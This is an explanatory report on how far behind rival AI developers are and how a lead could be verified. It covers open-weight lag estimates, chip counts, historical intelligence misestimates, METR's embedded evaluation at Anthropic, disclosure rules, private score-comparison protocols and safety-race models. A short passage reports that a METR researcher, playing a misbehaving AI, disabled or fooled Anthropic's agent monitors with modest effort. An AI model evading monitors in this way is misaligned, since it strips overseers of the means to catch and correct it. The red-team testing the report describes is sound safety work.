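*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives one of the shortest current estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds when a public closed model first reached the same score on a long-running index from Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

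This figure depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Fable 5.1 on November 4, when Moonshot released its weights. The lag has grown by a day every day since, and it will drop when a better open-weight model appears. Customers could use Kimi through Moonshot's paid service before they could download it. Willison (2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) tried it this way on October 23, when the lag was only 52 days.

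An average over time avoids this problem. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind on its general index since January 2026. The gap is larger in cybersecurity. Barry found in October that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

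Private tests also tend to show a larger gap than public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by eight to ten months on private ones and four to six on public ones. Developers of open-weight models may train more heavily for well-known tests, or the private tests may involve skills they have neglected. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 relies heavily on private tests and fits this pattern.

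| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 average | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 months |

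The later estimates of general ability in the table are lower, but they use different tests and models, so the table doesn't show that China is catching up. AISI's comparison with its own 2025 results is better evidence that the gap is narrowing, but only in cybersecurity and only up to the summer.

### Why the open-weight lag is not a country's lag

The open-weight lag can give an absurd answer about which country is ahead, because it depends on what companies choose to release as well as on what they can build. In Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind the closed frontier, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro is 93 days behind. This comparison wrongly puts the US almost three months behind China because it leaves out the strongest American models, which their developers keep closed.

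Chinese companies can also keep their models' weights private, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max. If a Chinese company has a better model that it keeps for itself or for the state, the open-weight lag makes China look further behind than it is. But American companies have unreleased models too, and leaving those out makes the gap look smaller than it is. Nobody outside the companies and their governments knows which error is larger.

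A follower can also be close behind without being able to lead. If its developers copy published methods or train on the outputs of American models, part of its progress depends on American progress. During an American pause, it would then catch up more slowly than its current lag suggests, and might slow down further once it caught up. If it relies on its own research, it could overtake the United States. The lag can be the same in both cases, so a government using it to decide how long a delay to accept also needs to know how much the follower's progress depends on American work.

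### Counting chips, and spying

Training and running frontier models takes large numbers of specialized chips, so governments also estimate how many a rival has. They can use export records, company accounts, factory output and satellite images of data centers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the US had about 75% of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China 15%. Its data covered perhaps 10–20% of the world total and would undercount a country that hid its machines.

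Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

Even an exact count of each country's computing power would be hard to convert into a lead in months. Suppose one country has five times as much computing power as another, and both use the same methods. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability threefold each year, the country with less will match the other's present models in about 18 months. If they cut it sixfold each year, it will take about 11 months.

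How chips are divided among developers also matters. If four American companies shared the 75% equally, each would have about 19%. If China put its whole 15% into one project, that project would have 80% as much as each American company. In practice China's chips are spread out too, since *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of the security risks from Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems. Chip counts are therefore better for judging how many copies of a model a country could run, or how large its future models could be, than for judging who is ahead today.

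Spying can in principle reveal what tests and chip counts miss, such as the score of an unreleased model or a plan to combine several companies' chips. But a source may know about only one laboratory, and a government whose spies find nothing can't tell whether they missed something. The public also can't check a claim based on secret evidence. Relying on secret evidence of this kind, the US has twice overestimated a rival's weapons program, and declassified records now show by how much.

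### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. Scientists who had fled Hitler feared that a German bomb would decide the war, and their fear helped start the American bomb program. In 1942, some of the scientists leading that program thought Germany might be a year ahead.

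In fact, the German authorities decided that year not to pursue a bomb on an industrial scale, and their physicists worked mainly on a reactor. The Allies had little direct evidence of this. British intelligence concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large program, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted proof.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, set up the Alsos mission in 1943 to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. Its soldiers and scientists followed the Allied armies through Italy, France and Germany, looking for laboratories, documents and physicists. In November 1944 they found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a colleague of Heisenberg, in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and would not get one soon. In April 1945 the mission reached the last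 German reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch. It had never sustained a chain reaction, which the Americans had achieved in Chicago in December 1942.

The finding removed the original reason for urgency but did not slow the Manhattan Project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up, but almost nobody else did. By then the US had built most of the factories and was still fighting Japan, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. Goudsmit recalled telling an American officer that the US would no longer need to use its bomb. The officer replied that if the US had such a weapon, it would use it. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

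Despite the overestimate, even a modest chance of a German bomb justified a large effort in 1942, because being second could have been disastrous. The harder decision came in late 1944, when good evidence about the German program arrived and had almost no effect on the pace of work. A government that races because of a rival may keep racing after the rival drops out, especially if it never decided what evidence would make it stop.

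### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. Over the next four years, American intelligence agencies repeatedly estimated how many ICBMs the Soviets had or would soon have. They later declassified these National Intelligence Estimates.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
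| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in operation |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number, 1961 | 4 launchers at the one operational base, Plesetsk |

The February 1960 forecast was 35 to 50 times too high. The agencies had no reliable view of Soviet missile bases, so they estimated what Soviet factories could produce and assumed that the leadership would want a large force early. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this thinking by boasting about mass production. But the first Soviet missile was huge and slow to prepare for launch, so the Soviets decided to build only a few and wait for a better one.

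American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force. This was stronger evidence against a force spread over many bases than against one concentrated at a few. Suppose the planes had covered half the places where a base could be. The chance of missing all of 20 randomly placed bases would be about one in a million, while the chance of missing a single large base would be one in two.

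The first successful Corona satellite returned film in August 1960 that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961, more satellite film, and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, had convinced most analysts that the Soviet missile force was tiny. Air Force intelligence, whose service wanted more bombers and missiles, disagreed and estimated the number at about 50.

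John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960 and sped up American missile programs in early 1961. After the estimate of Soviet missiles fell, the US kept building until it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in 1967. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said that year that the US would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He also accepted that the American buildup had influenced the Soviet one. Overestimating a rival may therefore strengthen it, because the rival responds to the buildup meant to match it.

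The US has also underestimated its rivals. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviets tested one that August, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project. Lowering every estimate of a rival would therefore be no safer than believing the highest one.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Analysts could settle the argument over the missile gap by counting launchers in satellite photographs, because launchers were large and stayed in one place. AI has no equivalent of those photographs. A satellite can find a data center and help analysts estimate its power supply, but it can't show what model is inside or how good it is.

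On the other hand, governments can test many of their rivals' AI products, which they could not do with German reactors or Soviet missiles. These tests suggest a gap of months between Chinese and American models, whereas Germany's nuclear program was years behind and the Soviet missile force was a small fraction of the size forecast. Better evidence about China might therefore confirm that the race is close.

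AI progresses so quickly that errors in judging who is ahead are harder to correct. After Sputnik, the US took almost four years to get the number of Soviet missiles roughly right. An assessment of today's AI models that took as long would be useless well before it was finished. A rival could also steal a frontier model's weights and, with enough chips, run the model almost immediately. Stolen weapon designs helped the Soviets test an atomic bomb in 1949, but they still had to build the reactors and factories first.

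## What outside evaluators can check

Evaluators can check a developer's claim to be ahead only as far as their access to its models and records allows. Four forms of checking were in use by late 2026.

| Form of checking | What evaluators see | What they publish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of public models | Answers to any question they pay to ask | Everything | Unreleased models |
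| Government tests before release | Some unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced | Results go mainly to officials and developers | Models the developer doesn't submit |
| Reviews of confidential risk reports | The full report and some supporting data | Conclusions, and whether redactions affected them | Anything the developer left out |
| Embedded evaluation | Internal data and staff, over weeks or months | Conclusions, and evidence the developer doesn't redact | Rivals' unreleased models |

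### Tests before and after release

Anyone can test a released model, publish the scores and let others repeat the work. But testers send their questions to a company's service and can't see what is behind it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users can't currently confirm which model answered them. A routing service might have substituted a cheaper one.

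Government testers have more access to models. According to NIST, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that are still unreleased, and developers frequently give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the US government since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

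CAISI is therefore one of the few bodies that could compare unreleased models from several leading American companies. NIST says the agreements support information sharing, voluntary product improvements and the government's understanding of AI competition, but it does not mention a public ranking. In August the White House and the companies agreed on a new voluntary framework, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government has not published it. Even a complete set of government results might not show which company leads, because a company can submit the model it is about to sell and keep a stronger one for its own research.

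### Reviews of confidential risk reports

Anthropic writes a full version of its risk reports and a redacted public version. METR reviews the section on the danger of AI automating AI research, and can read the full version. Anthropic can redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR can disclose that information was redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

Such a review can expose weak reasoning as well as missing facts. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, warned that surveys like the one Anthropic relied on rarely produce well-calibrated answers. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to do all of it. METR (2026) also published its original review and an account of the differences, so readers can see how its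 opinion changed once Anthropic planned revisions.

The next report, 186 pages long, came out on August 14. In it, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

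The confidential version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in that version implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

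Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate of 1.97, but nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish that from 2. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. The difference mattered because a doubling is also the threshold at which Anthropic's safety policy imposes further duties. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

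Reviewers still depend on what the developer gives them. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, METR said that its practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators are supposed to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported the idea.

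By mid-October, Anthropic had started giving a METR team employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Anthropic says its evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should not hold equity in the company they assess.

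METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the most detailed result so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team of about two and a half full-time people worked on it from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined forecasts for a future model, as well as data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power, staffing and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

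METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa. It could question the staff who produced the scores, but it did not reproduce the scores itself.

The main public evidence is the growth of Anthropic's capability index. METR dated each unreleased model by when most employees could use it, and found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

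Including unreleased internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The newer internal models continued the faster trend.

The interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not in METR's choice of method. Different assumptions about task difficulty produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Or other companies may tune their models more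 closely to benchmarks, so their scores would overstate their ability relative to Anthropic's.

METR judged overall that the pace had about doubled, based partly on evidence it could not publish. That judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, meaning tasks whose results are easy to grade. Progress on less clearly defined work could be slower.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If that is right and the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

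The interviews suggest why the share is hard to estimate. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, but now tried many more ideas because AI wrote the code. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

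The team found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check that finding, because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks. It also removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement in training methods) and details of its forecasts. METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

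This justification is plausible, because a rival that learned which methods had worked, or what was slowing Anthropic down, could save months of experiments. But Sam McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The public has to trust METR's judgment on the points where its evidence was strongest, and METR thinks people must do this "much more than would be ideal".

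That trust has some basis. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free tokens to use the company's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. It criticized them anyway, which makes its agreement with Anthropic on other points more credible.

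METR can report that evidence is missing but can't force a company to provide it. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this.

Even the redacted report was useful to outsiders. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded on November 6 that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold, four days before Anthropic announced that it had.

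### Why one company's records can't settle who leads

METR's assessment compares Anthropic with its own past. A company can double its pace and still be behind a rival. If the rival is 6 index points ahead and both gain 28 points a year, the rival will stay about two and a half months ahead. To find out whether Anthropic leads, METR would need to know what unreleased systems OpenAI, Google and others have.

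An evaluator that worked inside several companies could compare their best internal models by running the same tests on each with the same budget. It could also compare when each company reached a given score internally. Suppose company A's newest model scores 180, and company B's staff began using a model with that score two months ago. A is then two months behind B on that measure, whatever either company has released. The estimate would still contain measurement error, but the evaluator would not have to guess how far each company's internal model was ahead of its public one.

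METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The pilot examined the risk that companies' own AI agents would misbehave and did not rank the models. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary, indicates that participants confirmed they had shared their best models but could redact material or withdraw without public notice. A ranking on those terms would be unreliable, because a company that expected to do badly could withdraw.

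METR has also tested companies' systems for monitoring their agents. At Anthropic, a METR researcher played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and planning. Bot Mutiny reports that a three-week exercise with Redwood Research inside OpenAI also found weaknesses. Although these exercises tested safeguards, they show that competing companies will let the same evaluator in.

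A common evaluator would hold secrets that every company it evaluated wanted, making it an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit for running public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. It would be safer to keep each company's data on its own computers and let the evaluator take out only agreed scores and dates.

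### What companies have to disclose

In late September 2026, the White House announced the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with six companies. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies also pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and says the White House is considering giving the agreement legal force.

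Audits under the accord would help establish who leads only if the auditors measured the same things, and six companies could each hire a different auditor and get scores that can't be compared. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured, standardized safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify. Their claims to have the best model also lack a standard form that outsiders could verify.

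California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, and a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. It does not require developers to announce that they have a stronger unreleased model, so Anthropic's disclosure in August went beyond its requirements.

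The European Union's rules can alert officials earlier. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ operations, which can happen while the model is still in training. Companies can also sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign agree to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on the model's capabilities, tests and risks by the time it goes on sale in the EU, and the public may get a summary. These duties are aimed at models that companies put on the market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

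California and the EU give officials some warning about powerful models, but neither requires scores from a common test. An official who received every required document might learn that two companies had dangerous unreleased models and still not know which was more capable.

### Comparing two models without revealing their scores

Companies might agree to a comparison if it revealed only the winner. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao described the "millionaires' problem", in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much money they have. His solution also lets two companies find out whose AI system scored higher on a test without revealing the scores.

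Suppose companies A and B each convert a model's result to a whole number from 1 to 10. A has a 7 and B has a 5. A has published a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a number, and kept the private key that decrypts it.

1. B picks a large random number, x, and encrypts it with A's public key. It calls the result k, subtracts 4 from it (one less than B's score) and sends A the answer, k − 4.
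2. A decrypts ten consecutive numbers, from k − 4 to k + 5. The fifth is k, which decrypts to x. The other nine give meaningless numbers, and A can't tell which of the ten is x.
3. A divides all ten results by a random prime number and keeps the remainders. It leaves the first seven unchanged, because its score is 7, and adds 1 to the last three. It sends the list and the prime to B.
4. B looks at the fifth number, because its score is 5. This matches the remainder of x, so B knows that A's score is at least 5. If A had scored 4 or less, A would have added 1 to the fifth number and it would not match.
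5. B tells A the result.

A never learns B's score, and B learns only that A's is at least as high. Because A keeps only the remainders, B can't encrypt the other numbers again to see which ones A changed. A tie counts in A's favor, but the companies can detect ties by repeating the protocol with their roles reversed. Newer methods can efficiently compare scores on much finer scales.

The protocol is reliable only if both companies follow the rules. B could lie in the last step, and either company could enter a false score. If B could repeat the comparison with invented scores, it could also find A's exact score among 1,000 possibilities in ten runs by halving the range each time. Each company would therefore have to commit to one score before starting and prove that it was genuine.

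A zero-knowledge proof can convince outside evaluators that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype released in November 2026, lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given response. For a full comparison, the provider would also have to prove that it had scored the responses correctly.

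Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that such proofs take 70 to 95 times as much computation as running the model normally. Checking only a sample of answers would reduce this. Suppose a company commits to its answers to 1,000 questions, and the checker then demands proofs for 44 of them, chosen at random. If the company faked 100 answers, the checker has about a 99% chance of catching at least one. The proofs would take about as much computation as three or four ordinary runs of the whole test.

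Secure hardware is a cheaper option. Some chips can run a program in encrypted memory and sign a statement identifying it. Both companies could load their encrypted models into a machine with such a chip, which would run the test, output only the winner and erase everything else. But they would have to trust the chip's maker and whoever had physical control of the machine. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extracted signing keys from this kind of hardware with equipment costing less than $1,000.

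Even a perfectly secure comparison can misidentify the leader if a company enters the wrong model. A company has a reason to enter an older model if being first would bring stricter rules, or it might enter a version trained specially for the test if being first would impress investors. A proof that the chosen model produced the answers does not show that the company has nothing better. An embedded evaluator could check for a better model by looking at training records and asking which model the staff use for their hardest work.

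Weak elicitation can also reverse the result. Suppose A's model could score 160 and B's could score 158, but with the agreed tools they score only 155 and 157. The protocol's result, that B scored higher, would be correct even though A has the more capable model. Letting each company tune its own tools within a fixed budget might help, but the company with more experience of its own model would probably still have an advantage.

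A poor test can also pick the wrong leader. If both models get nearly everything right, the winner depends on luck. If most of the questions are about software engineering, a model that is better at math may lose. To guard against luck, the companies could have the protocol report a leader only when the gap between the scores exceeds a set margin, and otherwise report that the models are too close to rank. With a standard error of 2 points on each score, as in the earlier example based on Epoch's index, a margin of 4.7 points would give 95% confidence.

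### Whether to publish the result

A reliable public ranking would expose false claims to customers and investors. It could also reassure a company that was cutting safety testing short because it wrongly believed it was behind. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence applies only weakly here, because rivals would not learn which training methods to copy just from knowing who leads.

A ranking can encourage rivals even if it reveals nothing about how the systems were built. A company that learns it is second may work faster, and investors may give it more money if the gap looks small. The leader may also attract money and staff that help it accelerate. How much danger this adds depends on whether competitors take more risks when they know their positions.

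An evaluator could limit that danger by giving the result to the companies' boards and a regulator immediately and publishing it six months later. With leads of only a few months, the public ranking would be a poor guide to who was currently ahead, though it would still expose companies that had made false claims. However, investors in a share sale would learn the truth too late, and the result might leak to rivals before publication.

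If no company is clearly ahead, the evaluator has a stronger case for publishing immediately. The announcement would contradict any company that claimed a large lead, and it would not single out a leader for the others to chase. It could still increase the pressure on a company that had believed it was safely ahead, so the evaluator should also publish the margin of error. If that margin is six months, companies reported as "too close to rank" could still be several months apart.

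## What models of technology races say about knowing who leads

In mathematical models of technology races, competitors weigh safety against the chance of being first. Economists and political scientists use these models to study whether competitors take more risks when they know their positions in the race. The answer depends on how close they are, how much luck affects the result, and whether they learn about each other's abilities or each other's behavior.

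### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, developed an early model that many later ones extend. A number of teams, n, race to build the first powerful AI. Four other quantities describe the race:

- c is a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ.
- µ sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is large, a weak team usually can't make up the difference by being careless.
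- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- e is enmity, meaning how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works safely, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it.

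Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. They consider three cases. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Teams could have been in this position in 2013, when AI researchers knew what resources they had but not whether those resources could produce powerful AI. In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, every team knows the capabilities of all the teams.

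### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose there are two teams, both know everything, and the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Winning that way is worth almost s − D to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore gains by overtaking if:

s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e

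The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.25 without giving the follower a reason to overtake it, which means a 75% chance of disaster. The follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.05 to overtake. Winning that way would be worth at most 0.05 to the follower, and conceding is worth (1 − 0.8) × 0.25, which is also 0.05, so it has nothing to gain. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3, and it would do so because conceding would be worth only 0.1.

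In the model, a team that drops all precautions gains one unit of capability. If that would save the team ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months. With enmity of 0.8, the leader would need an eight-month lead to take full precautions, which is probably longer than the leads US frontier companies have over one another.

### Why more information can raise the danger

The formulas below are for two teams, and safety can't exceed 1. The last two columns give the average risk of disaster in two examples.

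| What teams know | Safety level | Risk if µ = 2 and e = 1 | Risk if µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(2e) | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | c/(1 + e) | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | D/e for the leader | 42% | 67% |

In both examples, the race is safest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds generally in their model. Each team is then as likely to win as any other, and can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result or just make its own victory more dangerous.

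A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak. But a weak team usually wins only if the other team is weak too, and races between two weak teams are rare when capabilities vary widely. When each team knows both capabilities, even a very strong leader cuts corners on safety if its rival is close behind. When µ is large, close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so full information is the most dangerous case. When µ and enmity are both low, full information can be safer than private information, as in the last column.

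These are averages over many possible races. In any one race, the effect of full information depends on what the teams learn. A team that learns it leads by more than e can take every precaution, while a team that learns it is level with its rival takes none.

### When a small lead does not settle the race

In this model the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck:

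chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k_A − k_B)))

Here k is a state's score, c − s, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 60% chance of winning if m is 2, and a 98% chance if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches D/e, so the earlier result is a special case.

When the model includes luck, full information is more dangerous than private information only if the race is decisive enough. In an example with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, this happens when m is above about 6, the level at which a score 0.2 higher gives a 77% chance of winning. Below that level, closely matched states gain too little from cutting corners to justify the risk, so both become more careful. States that know they are far apart also compete less. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

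Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. Public information seems to have helped when the gap was large. Many countries know they are far behind the nuclear powers, and most have accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of trying to catch up. But during the supposed missile gap, the United States didn't know it was ahead and built missiles quickly.

When the gap was small, secrecy may have helped. South Africa secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without starting a regional race. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly showed that the Soviet Union was ahead in space, and the US sped up its program and launched a satellite four months later. These cases show how the model might apply, but they are weak evidence for it because each has other plausible explanations. South Africa's neighbors, for example, might not have been able to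 build a bomb even if they had known.

It is hard to say how decisive the current AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when researchers know which steps lead to success, and developers can now forecast some of their progress from past trends. But Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on one science test lasted only eight days, and losing it didn't put Anthropic out of the race. Small leads may matter little for selling models but much more for being first to automate AI research. If so, publishing a ranking could be fairly safe now but become more dangerous as companies approach that goal.

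### When a follower can catch up

Armstrong and colleagues fix each team's capability before the race starts. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, lets capability grow during the race. In its model, two states pass through three levels of knowledge about a technology, and each always knows the other's level. At every step, a state can wait or deploy what it has. The most powerful version it can deploy is also the most dangerous until it reaches the highest level, where it can deploy without risk.

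In this model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In one set of examples, each time a follower deploys its best version, it has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If it catches up with the leader, it can deploy an equally capable version with a risk of only 1%. A follower that badly wants to win may deploy a crude version while it is behind, if that version has a reasonable chance of success, and become more careful once it catches up.

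If enmity is only moderate, or the follower's technology is too weak to win, the follower waits. The race then becomes more dangerous when the follower catches up, so a bigger lead doesn't always allow more safety once capabilities can change. However, higher enmity never makes the race safer in Stafford and colleagues' model. The main results also hold in their versions with more than two states and with no completely safe level of knowledge.

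The effects of disclosure can depend on whether it reveals a developer's position or its methods. Publishing methods may help a follower with no chance of winning become a capable one, which then starts to take risks. It may also help a capable but desperate follower catch up with the leader, which could make the follower more careful. If a confidential comparison revealed only the winner, a follower would learn that it is behind without getting help to catch up.

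### When there is more than one winner

In the basic model, only the winner uses its AI, so the loser's carelessness does no direct damage. In the earlier example, the follower keeps its safety at 0.05 so that it would win if the leader became more careful. If both sides deployed their systems and contributed equally to the risk, average safety would be 0.15 instead of 0.25, even if neither changed its behavior.

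States would probably choose less safety if the loser's precautions also affected the risk. In a version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model where they do, each state chooses a level of safety 45% lower than when only the winner's precautions count, unless the race was safe enough to begin with. This result assumes that neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states contribute equally to the risk. Each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution, but that caution slows it just as much.

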